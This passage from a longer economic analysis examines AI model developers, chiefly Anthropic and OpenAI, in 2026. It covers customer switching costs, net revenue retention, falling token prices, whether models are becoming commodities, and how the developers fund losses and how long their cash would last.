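A firm that replaces its customer-management program has to move years of sales records, retrain its staff and rebuild the links to its billing and email systems. It may also be partway through a contract it has paid for in advance. Because switching is so difficult, the seller can charge far more than the program costs to run.

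A developer that sells a model by the token holds very little of the customer's data, because the customer's own software keeps the records and sends whatever the model needs with each request. Chat products hold more. Sacra's *Anthropic* describes projects, memory and reusable instructions that build up in a Claude account, and a user who leaves would have to recreate them.

Habit does less to keep customers than it does with most software, because people give instructions to Claude and ChatGPT in the same ordinary language. Employers can also override their employees' habits. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, says companies are setting defaults that steer employees away from the most expensive models (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*).

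Whether integration keeps customers is harder to judge. A customer's software usually reaches a model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Switching models can be as simple as changing an address and a model name, then testing that everything still works, though the testing is a lot of work for a bank or a hospital. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other programs. It makes Claude more useful, but the same connections can also serve a rival's model. Customers would have more to rebuild if they switched after using Claude Managed Agents, a newer service in which Anthropic runs the agent and keeps track of its work.

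### What customers have promised

Long contracts do little to hold Anthropic's customers. Businesses that pay by consumption brought in about 80 per cent of first-half revenue, and much of the company's revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn.

Anthropic's contracted future revenue, which accountants call remaining performance obligations, was $10.8 billion at the end of June 2026 and $13.8 billion at the end of September. The September figure equals less than 11 weeks of sales at the third quarter's rate, and about a fifth of what Anthropic has committed to pay over the following year. Contracted future revenue rose by 28 per cent in the third quarter while revenue rose by 47 per cent, so it was smaller relative to sales in September than in June.

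Weak contracts show only that customers could leave. A household can change its electricity supplier at short notice and still stay for twenty years.

Kahn reports that Anthropic increasingly offers business customers cheaper tokens in return for non-cancellable multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. For example, a customer might expect to use $10 million of tokens next year, and Anthropic might offer 20 per cent off if the customer agrees to pay at least $6 million even if it leaves. Anthropic would then collect $8 million instead of $10 million if the customer stays, and $6 million instead of nothing if it leaves on the first day. The offer raises expected revenue only if the chance of losing the customer is more than one in four. A company with large fixed bills might reasonably make the offer even when that chance is lower.

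### Net revenue retention of 900 per cent

The best evidence that Anthropic's customers stay is its net revenue retention. This was about 900 per cent at the end of September 2026, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much. Armstrong compares this with a median of 110 per cent for listed software firms and a previous record of 189 per cent, which the data company Snowflake set in late 2019, when its product revenue was only about $69 million a quarter. In June, PitchBook (2026) had estimated Anthropic's retention at 140 per cent, with an upper bound of 170.

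Anthropic counts only "qualified customers" and leaves out people on its individual Pro and Max plans, who can cancel any month, so the figure covers the customers most likely to increase their spending. Even so, these customers matter a lot to revenue. As a rough calculation, if Anthropic's entire revenue of $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025 had grown ninefold with no new customers, it would have reached $12.4 billion a year later, or 73 per cent of the actual $17 billion.

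Net revenue retention can be very high even when many customers leave. For example, a company might have ten customers who each spend $100,000 in one year. The next year, six leave, three spend the same, and the tenth runs agents all day and spends $8.7 million. The group's spending has risen from $1 million to $9 million, so net revenue retention is 900 per cent. Without the extra purchases, retention would be 40 per cent, compared with the 84 per cent that Aleph found on that measure at the median software company.

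A customer can also stay but become less loyal. Suppose a company spent $1 million on models last year, all of it with Anthropic. This year it spends $20 million, with $9 million going to Anthropic and $11 million to OpenAI. Anthropic would record retention of 900 per cent for this customer, even though its share of the customer's spending fell from 100 to 45 per cent.

Anthropic probably did not lose customers on the scale of the first example. If customers who accounted for half of last year's spending had left, the rest would have had to spend eighteen times as much. But the 900 per cent comes from a year in which agents became useful and businesses everywhere bought more, so it is not evidence of what those customers would do in a year when their total spending was flat.

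### Customers who already pay a rival

Ramp's records show how easily businesses could move their spending between AI developers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8 per cent of the more than 85,000 American businesses that pay bills through Ramp's cards and software paid for AI in October. Of all the businesses, 44.8 per cent paid Anthropic and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI. Those shares add up to 85.4 per cent, so at least 28.6 per cent of the businesses, or half of those that buy AI, must have paid both. These businesses have already approved both suppliers and can move work from one to the other without signing anything.

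| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of business spending on model APIs, 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | not given |
| The same, 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | not given |
| Share of Ramp's businesses that pay the developer, October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | not given | 6.3% |

The API shares come from *2026* (2026), a study by Menlo Ventures, a venture firm that has invested in Anthropic. Google's share fell by more than half in a year, which shows how fast a strong developer can lose market share. Its sales may still have grown. Menlo Ventures estimates that all business spending on AI grew 5.4-fold, and if API spending grew as quickly, Google's API revenue more than doubled.

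In *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026), Kharazian says that AI spending is "not particularly sticky" and that billions of dollars can move between developers within a month of a new model's release. Sacra similarly finds that many companies use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work to whichever has the better model for a task. This fits Mowshowitz's view that weaker models slowed Anthropic's growth in the third quarter, after users disliked several versions of Opus. October was calmer, with spending on tokens rising by 2.1 per cent at OpenAI and 0.5 per cent at Anthropic.

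Some of the customers most likely to switch are companies that build products on Claude, because Anthropic may start competing with them. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product. The maker of the programming tool Cursor built one of its own models on a Chinese model that anyone can download.

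Anthropic depends heavily on a few large accounts. Its five biggest customers brought in about 25 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and 21 per cent in the third quarter. Losing an average-sized one of these five would have reduced that quarter's revenue by about $700 million. Anthropic also has many other large customers. According to Rijo, about 250 customers spent more than $10 million over the previous twelve months, and more than 1,900 spent over $1 million.

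### Complaints about the bill

Businesses began to complain about the cost of AI in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling the concern "the most fair criticism of AI so far". It also cites a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40 per cent of which said AI had cut their costs by less than 10 per cent. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The story is second-hand and the client is anonymous, but such a bill would be hard to run up by accident with ordinary software, which usually costs a set amount per user.

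In the spring, some companies encouraged employees to use as many tokens as they could. Amazon and Meta shut down their internal rankings of token use in May, and Roytburg reports that Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code. The most capable models' share of business token use fell from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent by September.

About 80 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from companies on Ramp comes from 1 per cent of businesses, so whether these heaviest users stay matters most. Most of them are technology, finance and technical-services firms backed by venture capital. The median firm in this group spent $7,400 per employee in July, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026). SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) treats July as the peak of the group's spending and links the stall that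 followed to Anthropic's slower growth.

The stall may have been short, because by October the same group was spending $10,200 per employee, 9 per cent more than in September. September's figure would then be about $9,400, well above the supposed peak, so Ramp has probably revised its figures. Firms in the top 10 per cent spent far less, at $801 per employee in October, and the median firm spent $16.32.

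Anthropic's revenue could grow by 47 per cent in the third quarter even if its customers' spending stalled in August. Suppose, for illustration, that it sold $3.0 billion in April, $3.8 billion in May and $4.75 billion in June, then $5.6 billion in July and $5.7 billion in each of the next two months. Third-quarter revenue would be 47 per cent higher than second-quarter revenue, with almost no growth after July. Sacra's more favourable estimates put annualised revenue at $65 billion in July and $80 billion at the end of October, an increase of 23 per cent in about three months, or roughly half the third quarter's growth rate.

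### The price of old ability and the price of new work

The price of using a model with a given level of ability falls very fast, but customers who keep moving to the newest models often spend more each year.

Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given test score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across six tests, the rate of decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The data end in early 2025. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline of roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

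The price of matching an older model has fallen much more than the price of the best available model. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens when it came out in March 2023. Less than two years later, a Google model matched its score on a general-knowledge test for 18 cents, about 200 times less. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, one of the most capable models of autumn 2026, costs $10 per million tokens of prompt and $50 per million tokens of answer, which averages $20 with three prompt tokens for every answer token. The price of a top model therefore fell by less than half in three and a half years.

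Agents then increase the number of tokens customers use. Say a programmer uses 5 million tokens a month of the best model at $10 per million and pays $50. A year later the same ability costs $1 per million, so the same work would cost $5. But the newest model can now complete whole tasks, so the programmer uses 100 million tokens of it a month at $8 per million and pays $800.

Epoch AI argues in an essay that the cost of running models may become less of a burden because the price of any given ability falls so quickly. That is true for a company with a fixed task, such as sorting customer emails, but a company that wants the best available AI programmer each year saves little.

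Agents have come to use far more tokens than people do. Menlo Ventures reports that they account for 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers software developers hundreds of models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices customers pay. The researchers don't pay for the agents, so their use suggests how much people would use them if cost hardly mattered.

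Most agents still seem to work for people who are at their desks. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reports that businesses' token use falls sharply at weekends, as their card spending does. A manager can therefore cut the bill by telling employees to use agents less, without redesigning an automatic process.

### How far prices fell in 2026

In March, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* reported that developers were expected to raise prices to show profits before going public. Instead, the average price of a token fell by about half.

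| Average price per million tokens | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data index, many models | $2.07 (late May) | just under $1 | 54% |
| Ramp index, OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.22 (late February) | about $0.63 | 48% |
| OpenRouter, closed models | $1.21 (January) | $0.52 | 57% |
| OpenRouter, open-weight models | $0.28 (January) | $0.084 | 70% |

The OpenRouter prices come from *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026). Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough chips can run the models. Closed models are available only from their developers and chosen partners.

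The average price can fall even when no seller cuts a price. If a customer moves half its work from a $10 model to a $2 model, it pays an average of $6. Caching also lowers the average, because developers charge much less for tokens already in the cache and agents reuse a lot of earlier text. If new prompt tokens cost $4 per million and cached ones cost 40 cents, a customer whose prompts are 80 per cent cached pays an average of $1.12.

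Actual price cuts were probably a small part of the fall in Anthropic's average price. Nolan reports from its filing that cheaper new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue would otherwise have been about $17.6 billion, so they reduced it by 3.4 per cent. The average price that Ramp's customers paid Anthropic fell much more, by 22 per cent between the start of August and early September. A cut of that size on all third-quarter sales would have reduced revenue by $4.8 billion. Some of the cuts came partway through the quarter, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Most of the fall must have come from customers choosing cheaper models and reusing more text.

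OpenAI cut its prices more sharply. In late July it lowered the prices of two smaller models by up to 80 per cent, within three days of the release of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Xu. By early September, Ramp's customers were paying OpenAI an average of 48 cents per million tokens and Anthropic 90 cents.

Lower prices help a developer only if customers buy enough extra tokens. Armstrong reports that Anthropic says each new release cuts the cost of a task by 25 to 45 per cent. To keep its revenue level, it then has to sell 33 to 82 per cent more tasks. It did much better than that after it cut prices with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, when quarterly revenue growth rose from 48 to 132 per cent. But Opus 4.5 was also a much better model, so the price cut cannot account for all of the increase.

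Spending growth looks weaker in recent months. Ramp's customers spent about the same on tokens in August and September while using more of them. In October total AI spending rose by 1.65 per cent while the price of a token fell by 21 per cent over roughly the same month, so token use must have grown by nearly 30 per cent.

### Are models a commodity?

A commodity is a good that buyers treat as the same whoever sells it, such as wheat. Nicolas sets out the case that AI models are becoming one, and then argues against it. The case has three premises:

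1. Rivals soon match any model.
2. Customers can switch between equally good models at almost no cost.
3. Sellers of interchangeable goods undercut one another until the price is close to marginal cost.

If all three are true, no developer can keep a margin large enough to pay for its research.

Rivals catch up, but they are not getting faster at it. According to Epoch AI figures that Nicolas cites, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months between 2023 and October 2025. The gap varies with the kind of work, and in October 2026 Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cyber-security skills. Anthropic and OpenAI release new models about every eight weeks, so by the time an open model matches one of theirs, they have usually released another.

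Many customers can switch developers easily, as the overlap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers shows, but few businesses have switched to open models. Roytburg reports that only 3.6 per cent of businesses on Ramp pay for open or Chinese models. Menlo Ventures estimates that such models account for 19 per cent of business use and 4 per cent of spending. On OpenRouter, they supply about 70 per cent of paid tokens, probably because the marketplace attracts developers who compare prices.

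Competition seems to push the prices of open models close to cost, because any company with chips can sell the same model. For this reason, *The Price of Progress* uses these prices to measure technical progress. Customers still pay much more for closed models. On OpenRouter in October, tokens from closed models cost 6.2 times as much as tokens from open ones, and closed models accounted for 72 per cent of spending but only about 30 per cent of tokens. Menlo Ventures' figures imply a similar ratio of 5.6.

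Customers who pay six times as much for a closed model often do so because a model's mistakes cost them more than its tokens. For example, a programming task might cost $1 with an open model and $6.20 with a closed one, with each failure wasting $50 of a programmer's time. If the open model fails 30 per cent of the time and the closed one 10 per cent, the total expected costs are $16 and $11.20, so the closed model is cheaper overall. If the open model's failure rate falls to 15 per cent, its total falls to $8.50, and the closed model is too expensive unless it has improved too.

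The most a customer should pay extra for the better model is the difference in failure rates multiplied by the cost of a failure. That is $10 in the first case, $2.50 in the second, and nothing for a task that both models always complete. The premium should therefore last longer for difficult work than for routine work. Ramp's data fit this fairly well. Engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, and 69.5 per cent of spending went to the most capable models. Customer service's share of spending has grown from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent, but Kharazian expects it to rely on cheaper, faster models. Xu cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that demand for frontier models has grown half as fast as total demand for tokens since December 2025.

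Between January and October, the premium on closed models over open ones fell from 93 cents per million tokens to 44 cents. Nicolas points out that the premium rose as a ratio, from 4.3 to 6.2 times, and treats this as evidence that closed models are not commodities. But a developer pays its researchers in dollars, and it now has to sell about twice as many tokens to earn the same dollar premium.

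Sellers with equally good models do not always compete away their margins. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but switching costs have kept its price from falling that low. A shortage of chips similarly protects model developers' margins. Suppose two developers each sell 10 units at $10, with a serving cost of $1.50 a unit, so each makes $85. If one cuts its price to $6, it makes $4.50 a unit and must sell 19 units to make more than before. If it has only enough chips to serve 15, it makes $67.50, which is less than it made at the old price.

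That protection weakens as chips become plentiful. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the past year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If the developer in the example could serve 25 units and won enough of its rival's customers to sell them all, the price cut would raise its profit to $112.50. New competitors would add to the pressure to cut prices. The share of Ramp's businesses that pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, and Kharazian expects a three-way race that forces OpenAI and Anthropic to lower prices.

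So far Anthropic's gross margin has not suffered. Nicolas cites a cost of revenue of $4.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, twice the first-half figure, which gives a third-quarter margin of about 86 per cent. Its serving costs fell along with its prices. But Anthropic earned that margin on models that were mostly less than six months old, so it has to keep spending on research to maintain it. A software firm with the same margin can rely partly on customers staying because switching is difficult.

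A 45 per cent price cut, with no increase in usage and no fall in serving costs, would have wiped out the $7.3 billion that Anthropic had left after paying for compute in the first half of 2026. If serving costs had also fallen by 45 per cent, its gross margin would have stayed at 85 per cent, but it would have needed to sell about 80 per cent more tokens to earn the same gross profit. OpenAI has less room to cut prices, because at its first-quarter margin of 39 per cent, a 45 per cent cut without cheaper serving would leave it selling tokens for less than they cost.

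## Who pays until profits arrive

A developer whose sales do not cover its costs needs outside funding, and under condition 5 that funding has to last until profits arrive. The fast software firm in the first section used $5.7 million before its first profitable year. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a forecast that OpenAI will use $45 billion of cash in 2026 alone.

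### Losses on paper and losses in cash

Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Its operating loss, which excludes changes in the value of financial instruments, was only $0.69 billion. *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue* (Blake, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the net loss to non-cash adjustments on convertible instruments.

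The most common of these is the convertible note, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company whose shares are worth $10 each borrows $100 million on a note that can be exchanged for 10 million shares. If the share price rises to $50, the note is worth $500 million and the company records a $400 million charge, although it has paid out no cash.

The charge reflects a real cost to the existing shareholders. If the company had waited and sold new shares at $50, it could have raised the same $100 million with 2 million shares instead of 10 million. But the charge uses no cash, and such charges end once the lenders have converted their notes into shares. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's noteholders have in effect already converted.

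Anthropic had a similar kind of net loss in 2025. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) puts the loss at $42 billion, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge.

OpenAI made a net loss of $60.4 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors, who used accounts that the Financial Times verified. Roughly $40 billion of that probably came from revaluing convertible and preferred shares and notes. The other $20.9 billion was an operating loss, on revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of about $34 billion.

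OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Wall Street Journal, adds that the third-quarter figure excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares. Including it brings the loss to $13.5 billion, the figure also given in Landymore's *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (2026).

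Even a company's operating loss can differ greatly from the cash it uses. Paying staff in shares adds to the loss but costs no cash. Buying a server, like buying the coffee shop's espresso machine, uses cash immediately but doesn't add to the loss at first. Such purchases matter more at OpenAI than at Anthropic because OpenAI more often buys its chips and servers instead of renting them, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) notes.

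| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6bn | $13.5bn |
| Cash generated or used | +$3.9bn, first half of 2026 | −$45bn, forecast for all of 2026 |
| Money in hand | $131bn in June 2026 | $130bn in December 2026 |
| Latest fundraising | $117.6bn in November | $20bn round not yet filled |

Mowshowitz cites Anthropic's filing as showing positive cash flow. That figure cannot include money from investors, because the company raised $65 billion from them in May alone. Anthropic probably generated cash despite an operating loss because it pays staff partly in shares.

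By June, Anthropic had raised about $141 billion in its lifetime and still held $131 billion. It had therefore used only about $10 billion more than its customers had paid it, an amount that OpenAI now gets through in less than three months. (Blake gives Anthropic's cash as $112.4 billion. The rest of the $131 billion is probably in investments that it can sell quickly.)

The $130 billion figure for OpenAI comes from an unnamed source, who told Forlini that the company has that much "on its balance sheet". The phrase usually means cash, but it could include other assets, in which case OpenAI has less to spend. OpenAI will need the money for a long time, since Dina quotes the Wall Street Journal's judgement that it "remains far off from profitability".

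### What investors and lenders get in return

The developers' money comes from several kinds of investor and lender, who want different things and would react differently to a bad year.

| Source | Example | What the provider gets | If sales disappoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture and other private investors | $65bn for Anthropic in May 2026 | Shares to sell later at a higher price | They lose money, and the developer owes them nothing |
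| Suppliers that invest | $26.0bn for Anthropic in November 2026 | Shares and a large customer | They lose money and orders |
| Suppliers that guarantee leases | Broadcom's cover for Anthropic's chips | Chip sales | The supplier covers lenders' losses |
| Lenders and leasing companies | $34.5bn for one set of chips | Fixed payments | The developer still owes the payments |
| Public shareholders | $91.6bn for Anthropic in November 2026 | Shares they can sell any day | The share price falls |

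In May, private investors put $65 billion into Anthropic in return for about 7 per cent of its shares, valuing the company at $965 billion including the new money. This is the safest kind of funding for a developer because it carries no interest and has no repayment date. But investors have to believe that somebody will later pay more for the shares, and a company that needs a new round every year has to persuade them each time.

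OpenAI is having trouble raising money. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, but it has since cut the target to $20 billion, Landymore reports, citing the Financial Times. EconoTimes gives its latest target valuation as $1.25 trillion. Investors complain that its finances are opaque and that it is spending cash too quickly. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's public offering.

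Suppliers have another reason to invest, because a developer spends much of the money on what they sell. Amazon lent Anthropic $8.0 billion on convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. It also has an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more and offers a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon $110 billion for computing, nearly fourteen times the $8.0 billion it lent. Anthropic (2026) announced that AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought $26.0 billion of its shares in November. All seven design or make chips, or rent out computing that runs on them.

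A guarantee lets a supplier support a customer without putting in cash upfront. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion that investors lent to the company leasing Google's chips to Anthropic. In October it agreed to a similar arrangement for a second chip lease of $63 billion, which Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone are funding. Dina explains that Broadcom absorbs the losses if Anthropic defaults.

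Broadcom's guarantee makes the loans safer only if Broadcom can pay. Anthropic would be most likely to default if demand for AI chips had collapsed, and Broadcom would then owe the lenders money while its own sales were falling and the chips were hard to lease to anyone else. Lenders to both deals therefore still depend on demand for AI, even though Anthropic's failure alone might not hurt them.

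The public offering brought in much more than any single private round. Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each for $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic. The offering was the largest ever by initial proceeds, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). The previous record holder, SpaceX, had raised $85.7 billion in total in June.

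Public shareholders got little control in exchange for their money, and those who dislike how Anthropic spends it can do little except sell. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company of its seven founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust elects most of the board. The suppliers' shares carry no votes.

A low share price still matters, because Anthropic would have to issue more shares to raise the same amount. At $83 a share and a valuation of $1.5 trillion, it has about 18 billion shares, counting those it has promised to staff and others. To raise another $50 billion at that price, it would have to issue about 600 million shares, adding 3 per cent to the total. At $20 it would have to issue 2.5 billion, or 14 per cent. The price would probably be lowest in the year when Anthropic most needed the money. The share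 price has already moved a lot, from about $82 in late November to more than $110 a week later.

### Following one dollar around the circle

A common objection to supplier investment is that the money returns to the supplier. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 in a developer, and the developer spends it on the cloud company's computing, which costs 65 cents to provide. The cloud company gets its dollar back, reports $1 of revenue and 35 cents of profit, and still owns the shares. In effect, it has paid 65 cents for shares priced at $1. The developer has used $1 of computing, and none of its own customers has paid for anything yet.

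This circular flow of money can also make both companies look financially stronger than they are. The cloud company's extra revenue looks like strong demand for data centres, which may encourage it to build more. If the developer then sells new shares at twice the price the cloud company paid, the cloud company can record a gain of $1 for each $1 it invested. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion on its investments in private companies, mainly because of Anthropic.

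Cape Fear Advisors calculate from OpenAI's 2025 accounts that about 81 per cent of the company's cost of revenue, and close to half of its $34 billion of total costs, went to Microsoft, which is also an investor in OpenAI.

This financing doesn't make the business a sham. A carmaker that lends customers the money to buy its cars also finances its own sales, and the arrangement works as long as the buyers earn wages elsewhere to repay the loans. For a developer, the equivalent of those wages is money from end customers. Dina also says, in an article on the Broadcom deal, that this money has to pay for the computing in the end.

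In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute. If the developer in the example did as well, it could pay for its compute with money from customers and have 72 cents per dollar of compute left for staff and other costs. It would have needed the cloud company's investment to get started but would no longer depend on it.

OpenAI's revenue does not yet cover its spending on compute. If the company earns $12.5 billion in the last quarter of 2026, in line with its annualised revenue of $50 billion, its revenue for the year will be about $35 billion. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute. Investors would have to supply about 30 cents of each dollar spent on compute, before any staff or marketing costs.

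Very little of the revenue seems to be circular. Two of OpenAI's investors, Microsoft and SoftBank, paid it $1.17 billion in 2025, or 9 per cent of its revenue. Anthropic's investors Amazon, Google and Microsoft handle some sales of Claude, but other businesses pay for most of those sales.

Investors' money also reaches developers less directly, through their customers, in amounts that are harder to measure. Most of the heaviest users on Ramp are firms backed by venture capital, and some of them pay for tokens with their investors' money. If a venture fund stopped supporting such a firm, Anthropic or OpenAI would lose a customer. A bad year for technology investors could therefore reduce a developer's sales and make new funding harder to find at the same time.

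### Developers with other income

Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, can fund their models from their other businesses, so they do not need to convince new investors every year that the models will eventually make money. Amazon, which released its first open model, Ergo, in early December, is in the same position.

Funding a developer that used as much cash as OpenAI would take about 30 per cent of the cash Amazon's operations generated in the year to March 2026. Capital spending already took nearly all of that cash. Amazon could still pay for such a developer by borrowing more or building fewer data centres, but its shareholders might object to either.

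A parent company can also accept a low margin on its models for longer, because they may help it sell something else. EconoTimes notes that Google uses its own chips, its cloud business and products that include its models to compete. This makes condition 4 harder for Anthropic and OpenAI to meet, because a rival that earns its profits from advertising may be able to keep token prices below what a stand-alone developer can afford.

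The advantage lasts only while the parent company wants to keep paying. Its managers can stop funding a weak model and use the chips for something more profitable. They might do so sooner than the founders of a stand-alone developer, who have no other business. Investors also find it harder to judge a developer inside a larger firm, because its costs are mixed with those of the firm's other businesses.

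Some of these firms earn money from Anthropic while they compete with it. SpaceX's first contract with Anthropic brings in $15 billion a year, which SpaceX can spend on xAI's models. Google competes with Anthropic, supplies it and owns shares in it, so it benefits from Anthropic's growth even when Anthropic wins a customer from Gemini.

Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If that ratio still held in the third quarter of 2026, the six earned around $2.7 billion from AI that quarter. The money comes from consumer apps, access to models, projects for businesses and governments, licences, and the extra cloud and advertising sales that AI brings them.

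Smaller developers are further from covering their costs, but they also need far less money. Z.ai spent nearly twelve times its revenue in the first half of 2025, compared with 2.6 times at OpenAI over the whole year, but its shortfall was about $285 million. The cash OpenAI expects to use in 2026 would cover losses at that rate for almost eighty years. Z.ai and MiniMax could therefore turn to the stock market in January 2026 for sums very small by American standards. Firms with large cloud or advertising businesses can also use money from those businesses to pay for their models, as Google does.

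### Is money the limit on Anthropic's growth?

Epoch AI argued in August 2026, using Anthropic as its example, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing for frontier AI. That forecast has held up well so far. Anthropic has since raised $117.6 billion, before fees, from the public and its suppliers. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the price was above the company's proposed range of $70 to $78. Banks have also agreed to fund the $63 billion chip lease.

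Anthropic's $131 billion from June and $117.6 billion from November come to about $249 billion. By a rough calculation, that money would last until the autumn of 2030 if sales never rose above the third quarter's rate of $67.8 billion a year and costs other than compute stayed at about $23 billion a year. Anthropic would be $26 billion short in the year to September 2027, and then $72 billion short each year as its commitments rose.

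| Anthropic's sales after September 2026 | When the money runs out |
|---|---|
| No growth, with the November money | Autumn 2030 |
| No growth, without the November money | Spring 2029 |
| A fall of a third, with the November money | Late 2029 |

The dates are based on even payments within each period and no compute purchases beyond Anthropic's commitments. They also leave out interest on its savings and count pay in shares as a cash expense, so the money might last somewhat longer. Despite these uncertainties, Anthropic could survive several bad years, whereas the software firm in the first section would have had to stop looking for new customers as soon as its investors refused to pay.

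Anthropic is less well protected if it keeps expanding. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and was running at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter. Two more years of growth at that rate would bring spending to $640 billion a year, and $249 billion would cover less than five months of it. No public offering has ever raised close to that much, so customers would have to pay for nearly all of this growth. Financing could therefore limit Anthropic's expansion within a few years, even if it doesn't now.

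### The case that the losses cannot last

In *AI's Brokenomics*, Zitron argued in June 2026 that the whole business would fail. In his account, Anthropic and OpenAI taught customers to expect cheap AI by selling subscriptions for much less than the tokens were worth. When the developers began charging business customers by the token in early 2026, those customers discovered the real price and objected. Zitron reported that Uber spent its AI budget for the year in one quarter. He expected price cuts to follow and to destroy whatever margin the developers had.

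His evidence on subscriptions comes from SemiAnalysis, which tested how much a subscriber could use before reaching the limit. A $200 monthly plan provided $8,000 of tokens from Anthropic or $14,000 from OpenAI, at list prices. If Anthropic spends 15 cents to deliver each dollar of tokens, a subscriber who uses the full allowance costs it $1,200 a month, six times what they pay. Anthropic would break even on a subscriber who uses a sixth of the allowance. At 45 cents, OpenAI's approximate cost for paying customers in 2025, OpenAI would break even on a subscriber who uses 3 per cent of its allowance.

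Those heavy users have not bankrupted Anthropic, because most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use. Its revenue also kept growing as token prices fell, and its gross margin stayed near 85 per cent. Anthropic's accounts show that serving was getting cheaper, contrary to what Zitron believed.

He also took the $230 billion that the two companies had raised in six months as a sign that their costs were about to rise sharply. That was a reasonable reading for OpenAI, but Anthropic still had most of the money it had ever raised, and seems to have been raising money partly because investors were willing to provide it.

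Zitron also calculated that the two companies would need combined revenue of $358 billion a year by 2029 to pay for their $1.1 trillion of computing commitments, and wrote that any slowdown in growth would be fatal. In the third quarter, their combined revenue was running at about $108 billion a year. To reach $358 billion three years later, they would have to grow by 49 per cent a year, much slower than they have grown so far. But Anthropic alone has since committed to pay $900.9 billion, so his target is probably too low.

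Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, but investors still put $117.6 billion into it a few weeks later. A slowdown does not ruin a company that is close to breaking even and has cash in reserve.

Zitron's warning fits OpenAI better. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20 per cent below what it had expected. If OpenAI had already committed to costs based on the higher figure, it would have to cover the shortfall of about $12.5 billion a year from its cash.

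If OpenAI kept using $45 billion of cash a year, its $130 billion would last until late 2029. If its cash use grew by 50 per cent a year, to $67.5 billion in 2027 and $101 billion in 2028, the money would run out in the summer of 2028. Suppliers and lenders would start asking for better terms well before then.

OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, which could give it several more years to reach a profit. Its business sales doubled in the third quarter, and it says that advertising is growing quickly. Anthropic's shares were trading 45 per cent above their offering price in early December, so the public is willing to buy shares in an AI developer. But when Anthropic went public, its customers were already paying more than its compute bill. Unless OpenAI's revenue starts growing again, it will have to ask public investors to pay for part of its computing as well.

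## Earlier companies that delayed profit under heavy costs

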